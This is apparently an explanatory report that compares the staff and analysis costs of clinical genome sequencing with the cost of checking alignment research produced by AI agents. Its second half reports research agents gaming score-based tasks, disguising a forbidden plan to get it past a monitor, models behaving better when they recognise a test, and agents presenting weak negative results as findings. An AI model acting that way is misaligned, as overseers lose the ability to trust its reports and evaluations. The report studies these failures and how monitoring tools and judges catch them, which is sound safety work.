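The warnings and the recorded costs cover different kinds of work. A hospital analyst looks for a variant that explains the patient's disorder and stops after working through the shortlist, while research on a genome has no set end. Four of the six projects Gordon's team studied involved some research, but the team left it out of their costs because Australia's public insurance can't pay for it. They found research hard to separate from testing when the people analysing the data were also making discoveries.

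Costs can be much higher where the work is closer to research. Gordon's team cite a Canadian study by Weymann and colleagues, which followed patients with advanced cancer for three years and found that using whole-genome analysis to guide their treatment cost CA$34,886 per patient. That is more than six times the CA$5,519 that Tsiplova and colleagues found for children with autism, also in Canada, but still only about a quarter of $100,000.

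Hospitals also review few variants. In the Scottish study, an average of four variants per family reached a specialist, and interpreting them cost £305, or about £76 each. The Stanford team reviewed around a hundred variants in each healthy adult and spent about 96 hours per person. At the Australian rate of AU$134 an hour, that time would cost about AU$12,900, more than the AU$11,589 that Mordaunt's team found for a complete family test. If doctors did all the work, at AU$368 an hour, it would cost about AU$35,000.

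Part of the saving comes from analysing less of the genome. At SickKids, analysts concentrated on the protein-coding regions even when they had the whole genome, because variants elsewhere are hard to interpret. In this trial, the whole-genome test cost CA$1,475 more per family than the exome test. It produced a diagnosis in 32.7% of families, compared with 35.9% for the exome, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wu's team expect whole genomes to do better as software becomes able to detect more kinds of variant.

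The cost of analysis per patient also depends on how many patients a project has. Gordon's team costed two whole-genome projects whose data the same Brisbane institute analysed with much the same software. The analysis cost AU$99 per patient in the project with 100 patients and AU$778 in the project with three. At the study's wages, that is about two hours of work per patient in the larger project and fifteen or more in the smaller one. Setting up an analysis takes about as long for three patients as for a hundred, so small projects pay far more per patient. An analyst who has just installed an unfamiliar program spends much of the first week choosing settings and finding out why the output looks wrong. Sboner's team warned that this human time could exceed the computing time.

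Other people had also already done much of the interpretation, at no charge to the hospital. When an analyst dismisses a variant because a public database shows that thousands of healthy people carry it, the laboratory pays for a few minutes of work, but others paid to build the database.

The newborn programme shows how large this hidden work can be. It will sequence 100,000 babies and screen for more than 200 rare conditions in about 500 genes, according to *Estimating the value of genomic newborn screening in England* (2026). In *Evaluating whole genome sequencing for rare diseases in newborn screening*, Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2025) estimated that five reviewers would need 23 years to assess the evidence on 200 such conditions, or about seven months of one person's time per condition. This work has to be done first, even though it comes to only about two hours per baby when spread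 over 100,000 babies, and would come to very little per baby over a permanent national programme.

### What an unsolved case costs

Costings record the money that a laboratory spends, and a laboratory spends nothing on a case after closing it. Wu's team split the 324 families who had whole-genome tests by the result:

| Result | Families | Labour per family | Total per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial diagnosis | 106 | CA$593 | CA$4,351 |
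| Possible diagnosis, mostly variants of uncertain significance | 82 | CA$619 | CA$4,383 |
| No diagnosis | 136 | CA$573 | CA$4,326 |

The most expensive group cost only CA$57 more than the cheapest. Two-thirds of the families received no firm diagnosis, and their tests cost almost the same as the successful ones. In most of these cases the analysts had run out of evidence, so another day of work would probably have changed little. If the laboratory had kept working on every unsolved case until it had an answer, with experiments on cells and a search for other patients, the costs might well have reached the sums people feared in 2010.

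Total spending divided by the number of families diagnosed is a better measure of what an answer costs. It was about CA$13,300 for the whole-genome tests and about CA$8,100 for the exome tests. These figures leave out any value from uncertain results that later evidence settles. They also exclude re-analysis, which Wu's team mention as a possible extra cost.

Cost estimates also leave out waiting time. *Rapid Paediatric Sequencing (RaPS)*, a study of critically ill children in the UK, reports that an exome analysis for one family cost £1,500 and took 112 days. At SickKids, the analyst and the laboratory director together spent less than five hours on an average family. If British laboratories needed a similar amount of staff time, the sample or the data spent nearly all of those 112 days in a queue or on a machine. The length of the delay doesn't show which step was short of capacity.

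Delay can cost more than the test. The same study put a day in intensive care at £4,500, and the chemicals and software for a rapid family genome at £6,105 to £8,605. A result that gets a child out of intensive care two days sooner would cover those costs, but the saving would go to the ward's budget, so a laboratory manager who looks only at the cost per test has little reason to pay for a faster result.

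### When staff would cost more than sequencing

Analysis looks cheap in the table partly because sequencing stayed expensive for hospitals. SickKids spent CA$892 per genome on chemicals for preparation and sequencing, several times the $200 that Illumina claims for its newer machines. Schwarze's team concluded that a single laboratory would probably pay more than $1,000 per genome, and that the price would fall only with much cheaper consumables and large-scale sequencing. In Brisbane, a project that sent 383 exomes to a company in one batch paid AU$750 each for sequencing. Another project, with ten patients, paid over AU$2,000 each for the same steps, although those patients needed both tumour and blood samples.

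If the SickKids laboratory could buy its chemicals for CA$100 per genome and its other costs stayed the same, a family test would cost CA$1,987 instead of CA$4,364. Staff and software would make up 62% of that cost instead of 28%. Even with free chemicals, the cost would fall only 2.6-fold. Analysis could therefore still come to dominate the cost, as forecast, even if it became no more expensive.

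Wu's team recorded how long people worked on each family, which helps estimate how many staff a laboratory needs. For a whole-genome test, an analyst spent 201 minutes on average and the laboratory director 88. In roughly a quarter of cases, they also consulted a clinical geneticist for about ten minutes. Mardis had described a "dream team" for each patient a decade earlier, but in Wu's study two people did most of the work. Analyst time varied widely, with one family taking 50 minutes and another 13 hours.

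The hospital's two main sequencing machines ran about 4,600 samples a year. If all of them were whole genomes for family tests, and a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, the laboratory would need about three analysts and 1.3 directors to keep up, which is a manageable team for a large hospital.

Ultima claims that its largest sequencer, a newer machine, can read more than 60,000 genomes a year, enough for 20,000 families. At the same number of minutes per family, interpreting them would take about 39 analysts and 17 directors. If the directors are doctors, the staff time would cost close to AU$20 million a year at Australian rates, or roughly US$13 million. The chemicals would cost US$3.6 million at the $60 per genome that Ultima claims, so interpretation would cost more than three times as much as sequencing. The laboratory would also have to find 17 directors, who need a rare qualification,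 before the machine could run at capacity on this kind of work.

Wu's team report that analysts had been getting faster, and better software should speed them up further. But the minutes per family would have to fall by more than 90% for the three-analyst team to handle the output of Ultima's machine.

### Shortages, pay and training

The evidence on shortages of genome interpreters is weaker than the evidence on cost. Waiting times, such as the 112 days in the UK, have several causes. UCL's *Generation Study* (2025), an interim evaluation of the newborn programme in England, reports trouble recruiting and keeping staff, but these appear to be the staff who enrol families rather than those who interpret genomes.

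Pay is weak evidence of whether bioinformaticians are scarce. In Mordaunt's preprint, an hour of a bioinformatician's time costs public laboratories AU$121, slightly less than a medical scientist's AU$134, so laboratories don't seem to be paying extra for computing skills. But these figures come from published state pay scales, which a single laboratory can't raise when it fails to fill a post. A shortage would show up instead as vacancies and delays, and the preprint covers only pay. Doctors cost AU$368 an hour, nearly three times as much as scientists, so laboratories have a reason to leave as much work as possible to scientists and use doctors mainly for the final judgement.

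There is better evidence that biologists felt short of skills. In 2017, Barone, Williams and Micklos published a survey of 704 investigators with grants from the biology division of the US National Science Foundation. Nearly 90% were already analysing large datasets or expected to do so soon. They said their most pressing unmet needs were training in combining different kinds of data, managing data, and running analyses on large computers. Earlier surveys had emphasised the need for the computers themselves. The investigators worked in all areas of biology, so their answers don't measure the shortage of people who can interpret a patient's genome, but they do suggest that by the mid-2010s many biologists found it easier to get computers than to learn to use them.

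Training is also missing from the costings. Gordon's team excluded it, along with laboratory accreditation, because neither belongs to any single test. The years a laboratory director spends qualifying are counted only indirectly, through the salary. A health service that budgets from the cost per test will therefore leave out training, which takes longest to provide. A new sequencing machine can arrive within months of being ordered, but a hospital can hire another director only if someone paid for a training post years earlier.

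Public accounts of sequencing spending don't show whether funders moved their savings into interpretation. The budget of NHGRI's sequencing centres fell by about 70% between 2002 and 2020, but it covered only producing sequence, so the savings could have paid for analysts or gone elsewhere.

The SickKids trial was part of an Ontario pilot programme whose spending is easier to follow. Genome Canada, Ontario Genomics and the province's health ministry funded the programme, which tested 1,472 families over two years for CA$4.73 million. Based on average costs per family, about CA$890,000 went on staff and CA$520,000 on software, together 30% of the total. The costing has no line for training, or for reopening the 218 whole-genome cases that ended without a firm diagnosis.

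## What AI agents produce in alignment research, and how it is checked

Since 2025, research agents have made most kinds of results from alignment experiments much easier to produce. Checking those results has become easier only where there is a quick way to tell good ones from bad ones.

| Result | What it is | What has become cheap | What is still expensive or scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | How often a model behaves as intended on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or scenarios | Running the benchmark, and trying hundreds of ways to improve the score | Building a benchmark that measures the right thing |
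| Transcripts | Records of the model's test runs | Generating thousands and searching them | Careful reading by people |
| Models with a known fault | Models that researchers train to lie, cheat or hide a goal, so they can check whether a method detects it | Training small, openly available models | Doing the same with the strongest models |
| Feature labels | Short descriptions of patterns of activity inside a model | Writing the labels | Finding out whether they are right |
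| Written claims | A paper or report | The writing | Deciding whether the evidence supports the claim |

Limited access to the strongest models also constrains outside researchers. They can pay to use a leading model as a research agent, but companies rarely let them retrain it freely or examine its internal workings. Most outside experiments therefore use small open models, and the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

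### Agents with a score to improve

The strongest evidence that agents can do alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The project came out of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It targeted ten known faults, including deception, helping with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, the team chose a small open model and three to five benchmarks. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for ways to train the fault out:

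1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five others each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so they couldn't change the rationale afterwards.
3. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another checked that the code matched the paper.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored it.
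5. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and started again, for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on the three benchmarks. Unlike an ordinary average, the geometric mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

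For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not generalise. So success depended on people choosing and validating several good measures of each fault beforehand.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, who averaged two and a half years in the field and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea once and never saw its score, while the agents could revise theirs. For three of the faults, the human ideas were also easy to beat, since none both passed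 the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was. To guard against this, the team used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one with Petri, an automated audit that had not been used in the choice. The chosen method did better than the untrained model there too, for almost every fault.

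The agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, and the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. This excludes about 75 hours of GPU time, but even with that included, a group with a modest budget could repeat the search many times.

In a larger test of the approach on a strong model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It could write only training data, not new training methods, and it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that, for these ten faults, a few thousand well-chosen examples can replace much of the usual alignment training. The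 experiment needed an unreleased version of the model, so nobody outside Anthropic could have run it.

The agents' methods were also less varied than their number suggests. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. When Chen and colleagues made agents submit only ideas that an AI judge considered novel, the audit result was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

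### The same model with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a task without a score. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers already submitted to a leading AI conference and had an agent work on each. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is seeing data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and a separate budget for graphics chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

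The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to deal with practical problems, extend a deadline and ask for unreadable drafts to be rewritten. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong mostly in deciding what to do next. Their opening hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half their budget for model calls. They also presented weak negative results as real findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such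 signal could work.

Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents to have other AI systems review their drafts. The agents' own reviewing program rejected every draft over fifteen rounds and raised many of the points the human experts later made. But it listed the serious problems among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. When one outside AI reviewer recommended acceptance, both agents gave that verdict too much weight. It isn't clear whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about them.

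The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result describes the agents of mid-2026.

Since the same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, the difference probably lies in the task. In Chen's study, people had already turned a vague goal into a number, and an agent could learn within an hour or two whether an idea worked. In Kirgis's study, the agent had to decide what would count as an answer, as it would in a lot of alignment research. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to such research, for example to finding undiscovered faults, for which there is no benchmark.

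### What happened to review when output doubled

Software companies have already had to check far more AI-written work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical chief asked for output to double within a year, measured in pull requests, the packages of code changes that developers submit for approval. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Some of this increase would have happened without AI tools, and the study's main estimate is that the tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

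Reviewing didn't keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share where a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. The total number of pull requests that people commented on rose about 1.7-fold, mostly because there were more reviewers. The number that no person looked at rose roughly ninefold.

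The company didn't see more failures. The share of changes it cancelled didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. A faulty program tends to crash or annoy a customer eventually, which gives its owners a second chance to catch the mistake. But a wrong conclusion about whether a model is safe may cause no visible trouble until the model is in a situation that matters.

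The company's spending on its main AI tool also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 the following April, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even at a low hourly price, agents can be expensive if people use them for everything.

### AI reviewers

Well-written text used to be a rough sign of careful work because it took months to produce. Now it takes almost no effort, so Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers should mostly disregard the prose. He expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers, because one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

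Recent tests suggest that AI reviews are useful but overlap too much with one another to replace a group of people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers made, 81.8% were correct. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same point only 3.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for two AI reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. Three AI reviewers together criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms.

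*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a similar view among people who used AI reviews in a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of survey respondents, 53.9% found the reviews useful and 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that an AI review had changed their opinion of a paper.

Overlap matters most when agents also write the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan of having AI do alignment research could fail even if no agent sabotages the research. Much of the work involves judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a set of experiments justifies calling a model safe. If agents make systematic errors in those judgements, and neither people nor other agents notice, developers will end up confident in a model that isn't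 aligned. They would be better off with research that visibly failed, because they would then know they had no solution.

The chance that an error gets past review depends on how often the author and the reviewer make the same mistake. If an agent makes a serious error in 10% of its reports and a reviewer independently misses 20% of errors, 2% of reports go out with an undetected error. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misses 80% of the agent's errors, the figure is 8%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones for alignment research.

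### Seven hundred mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has the best automatic check of any research field, so it is a good place to see what work remains after checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. It said it gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of its most powerful ChatGPT service. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. But OpenAI didn't release the model or the prompts, so outsiders can't confirm this.

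About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Computer scientists have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. Checking a proof this way takes no mathematical judgement, however long the proof.

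The remaining 58% need human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised another fourteen. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors in some of the proofs without Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

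Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If each group of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems. Readers who see only the successes can't tell which kinds of problems it handles well. They would have the same difficulty with an agent that runs hundreds of alignment experiments and reports only the ones that worked.

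The quality of the writing varied a lot. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. It had published ten results with more care in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI's staff helped to prepare those papers and took responsibility for their correctness. It is much harder for a company to take that responsibility for 722 papers.

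#### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written in code, but not that the code means the same as the paper. Suppose a paper claims that every function with property A has property B, and the code proves this only for functions that also have property C. The kernel accepts the code, but the paper's claim is still unproved.

Something like this happened with OpenAI's most famous result, a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, compared the published proof with its Lean code and found that the code often put stronger conditions on the functions involved. The machine check therefore didn't show that the published argument was correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid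 solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

Some proofs have since become too long for people to read. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, or roughly 250,000 pages according to Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit organisation behind Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Mathematicians can still check the statement of the theorem, which is short, but it is unclear whether anyone will understand why it is true.

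Alignment researchers have nothing like the kernel. The claim "this model will not deceive its users" covers situations that nobody can list in advance, and there is no agreed way to write it as code. Researchers have to rely on evidence from tests, much of it in transcripts.

### Reading transcripts by machine

A long test of an AI agent can produce a transcript of hundreds of pages, and a project may have thousands of these transcripts. The final score doesn't show how the agent reached it. The agent may have passed by cheating, or failed because the test environment was broken. Several tools now have an AI model read the transcripts.

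**Docent**, from the research organisation Transluce, is a tool for exploring collections of transcripts. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the agent claims to have run a test that it did not run", and an AI judge reads each transcript and marks the passages where the behaviour seems to occur. The user then reads these passages and makes the description more precise, since the first version is usually too vague.

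Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs small programs called scanners over large sets of transcripts. Some scanners search for fixed text patterns, which is fast and exact, and others ask an AI model a question. Researchers can check a scanner by running it on transcripts people have already labelled.

Anthropic's **Petri** also produces the transcripts it judges. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as the model discovering fraud at the company where it works. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and everything else in the scene, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The model under test responds, and a third model, the judge, scores the conversation. In Chen and colleagues' version, the conversations lasted one, three or five turns. A researcher can try dozens of situations in an afternoon, whereas building a single one by hand used to take much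 longer.

A judge's verdicts are useful only if someone has measured how often they are wrong. In an invented case, a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and the judge catches 90% of the cheating transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 15% of the 585 flagged transcripts contain cheating. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take a person nearly 100 hours, which is tedious but possible. It is harder to find out how much the judge missed, because a person would have to read about 940 unflagged transcripts to find one that contains cheating. Researchers can instead make transcripts that contain the behaviour, for instance with a model they have trained to cheat, and count how many the judge flags. These may be easier to detect than real cases, because a model deliberately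 trained to cheat may do so more crudely than one that learned to by accident.

Chen and colleagues used this kind of reading to check their own agents. A monitor scanned the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious record in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 methods, or 2.4% of the total. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents had imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. The team did not report any of the 39 methods.

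The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Most of the agents ran on the same model that confirmed the cheating, so it may share their blind spots. The team notes that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model with a stronger drive to maximise its score might manipulate the tests or report only its best runs.

### Labels for what happens inside a model

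Some researchers look inside the model instead of at its behaviour. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can break these down into features, patterns that become active for particular kinds of text. A large model may have millions, far too many for people to study one by one, so an AI model writes the labels:

1. Software collects the passages in which a feature is most active.
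2. An AI model reads them and writes a short description, such as "mentions of Canada".
3. Another AI model receives only the description and predicts where the feature will be active in new passages.
4. The score is how closely the predictions match the real activity.

OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Most of the labels scored poorly on the researchers' own measure, but more than 1,000 neurons got labels with high scores.

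High scores turned out to be weak evidence that a label is right. Jing Huang and colleagues at Stanford tested some of OpenAI's most confident labels in two ways. They checked whether each neuron was active for all the texts its label described and no others, and found high error rates. They also changed the neuron's activity to see whether the model's output changed as the label implied, and found little or no sign that it did. Later work on networks with random settings, which have learned nothing, found features that scored about as well as those of trained networks, so a label can describe the text well without showing what the model has learned.

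Labels go wrong partly because the AI model writing them may see only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. A feature labelled "mentions of Canada" may also respond weakly to ice hockey and cold weather, so switching it off to stop a model talking about Canada could damage the model's handling of many other topics. Testing a label by changing the feature takes a separate experiment for each label, with a prediction made in advance. Agents can run these experiments, but someone has to decide what changing a feature for deception should do, which is much less obvious than for Canada.

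### When the model recognises the test

Every method so far assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But models can often recognise a test, for example because the situation is implausibly neat, the company's name is made up, or the temptation is too obvious. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations and never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of the tests. Then

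misbehaviour in tests = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0% = 0.4%

which is a fifth of the true rate. A researcher with 1,000 transcripts would get a rough estimate of 0.4%, and one with a million would get a very precise estimate of 0.4%. More transcripts reduce random error but leave this bias untouched, just as a larger genetic study doesn't correct for differences in ancestry.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using transcripts of both. The best models did much better than chance but not quite as well as people. These models were older than those in the studies above, and newer ones are probably better at it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible.

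Researchers usually check whether a model recognises that it is being tested by having an AI judge search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This gives a lower limit on how often recognition occurs, because a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. Researchers can also find the internal features that become active when a model sees a test, weaken them, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. This inference holds only if the researchers have labelled those features correctly.

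If developers reward a model for doing well in audits, it may learn to recognise audits instead of learning to behave well. So when Chen and colleagues' agents trained larger models against Petri, the team rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested.

Developers can also study records of ordinary use, where a model has little reason to suspect a test. These records show how often the model flatters people or invents facts. They provide little evidence about how it behaves in dangerous situations, such as a chance to disable its monitoring software, because these rarely come up in ordinary use.

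## Which lessons from sequencing carry over to alignment research

Suppose an alignment study takes 40 hours of a researcher's time to run and 10 hours to check. Checking means reading transcripts, looking for flaws in the set-up and deciding whether the result supports the claim. A team with 2,000 hours a year finishes 40 studies. Research agents then cut the running time to 0.4 hours, a hundredfold fall, while checking still takes 10:

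studies per year = 2,000 / (0.4 + 10) ≈ 192

The team now finishes 4.8 times as many studies as before. If running them took no time, it would finish 200, five times the original number, and it couldn't finish more without reducing the checking time. At the current running speed, halving the checking time would raise the number to 370.

Even the 4.8-fold increase is possible only if the people who used to run experiments can also check them. The team used to spend 1,600 hours a year running experiments and 400 checking them. If one senior researcher does all the checking and still has only 400 hours for it, the team still finishes 40 studies a year, even though its other members could run 4,000.

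There is little real data to compare with this example. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, mentions an informal poll of alignment managers there from around November 2025. They would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. A manager who would give up a quarter of a team values the tools at about a third more output, far less than 4.8 times as much. Agents have improved since then, but the managers' answers are what one would expect if the tools had sped up only part of the work.

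Genomics went through a similar change from 2008, and its history suggests five predictions for alignment research.

### Engineers will relieve shortages of storage and computing

Geneticists' first worries included storage and processing, and engineers solved most of both problems within a few years. Laboratories could calculate how much work there was, software could split it among as many machines as they could afford, and suppliers had a commercial reason to make it cheaper. Much of the computing in alignment research is similar. A 300-page transcript takes up about a megabyte, so the mapped reads of one genome take up as much space as about 300,000 transcripts. At the cloud prices NIH paid in 2020, storing a million transcripts would cost $15 a month.

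This prediction will have failed if, five years from now, teams with ordinary budgets still name computing as the main reason they abandon planned experiments. A growing computing bill would not refute it, because alignment researchers will probably find more uses for experiments as they get cheaper. According to Century of Bio's *On AI Infrastructure in Biology*, scientists kept finding ways to use more sequencing as its price fell, including a 2022 experiment that sequenced more than two million single cells.

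In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith considers the possibility that ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, produces scheming models, which secretly pursue goals of their own. Researchers might then have to repeat pre-training in many different ways, which would quickly become expensive. Access to the strongest models is a separate problem that cheaper chips won't solve, because companies choose who gets it.

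### Agents will take over work that has a truth set, and the rest will queue

Engineers could automate variant calling because they could use truth sets to measure which program was better. Nobody has a comparable reference for a patient without a genetic diagnosis, so specialists still judge each family's case. Similarly, research agents did well in Anthropic's study of ten known faults, for which people had already devised scores, but badly on the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues set them.

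*Alignment is not solved* lists other areas of alignment research where a score exists. In one, researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker model, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They then calculate

performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

where the best score comes from training the strong model on correct answers. An agent can work on raising this number without supervision, but only because someone has the correct answers. Leike reports little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, although his team's work on supervising AI systems focused on them for much of 2025.

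*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of automated research, describes systems that are better at producing ideas, code and figures than at verifying them. Agents' code may run without errors but carry out the wrong algorithm, and their ideas lose more of their apparent promise when implemented than human ideas do.

Some people in the field expect that training on more tasks with checkable answers will also give models good judgement on tasks without them. If they are right, agents will start to give good answers to open questions before anyone builds a truth set for those questions, and the prediction is wrong. The evidence would have to be results that other groups later confirm, because good reviews could just mean that agents had learned to write persuasively.

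### More experiments will remove chance findings but won't fix a bad test

Larger samples ended the false discoveries about depression genes, but more data did not settle the argument over ENCODE or make a poor disease model predict which drugs would work. A neuroscience example in the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research* shows why repetition doesn't help in such cases. The commenter had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. Repeating the two experiments would probably give the same two numbers. The commenter thinks one experiment relied on a false assumption, because a messenger can leave the gap between cells well before a cell reabsorbs it.

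An honesty test for AI models could go wrong in the same way if it measured whether the model recognises the test instead of whether the model is honest. Having agents run the test more often would not fix this.

Piling up different studies doesn't necessarily help either. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but which all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show what this does. Say the chance of scheming is 50% before the papers and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would bring the chance down to 0.1%. But if there is a one in five chance that the shared theory is wrong, and the papers then show nothing, the result is

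0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 10%

This is a hundred times higher, and an eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change it.

To refute the prediction, a developer would have to add more tests of the same kind to a set whose random error was already negligible, and find that the larger set predicted the behaviour of released models better.

### Shared reference collections will make later results cheaper to interpret

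A specialist can dismiss a common variant in minutes because other people built a database of healthy people's genomes. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) gives a general reason why such collections are worth building. An author constructs an argument once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it, so saving each reader even a little work adds up.

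Alignment researchers could collect models with known faults, human-labelled transcripts, and the scores of many ordinary models on each test. The scores would serve the same purpose as variant frequencies in genomics. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method made a model deceive users in 3% of tests. If twenty models trained in the usual way deceive users in 2% to 4% of tests, a researcher can set the finding aside without reading a transcript. Without those scores, someone has to run the comparison or investigate a result that is within the normal range.

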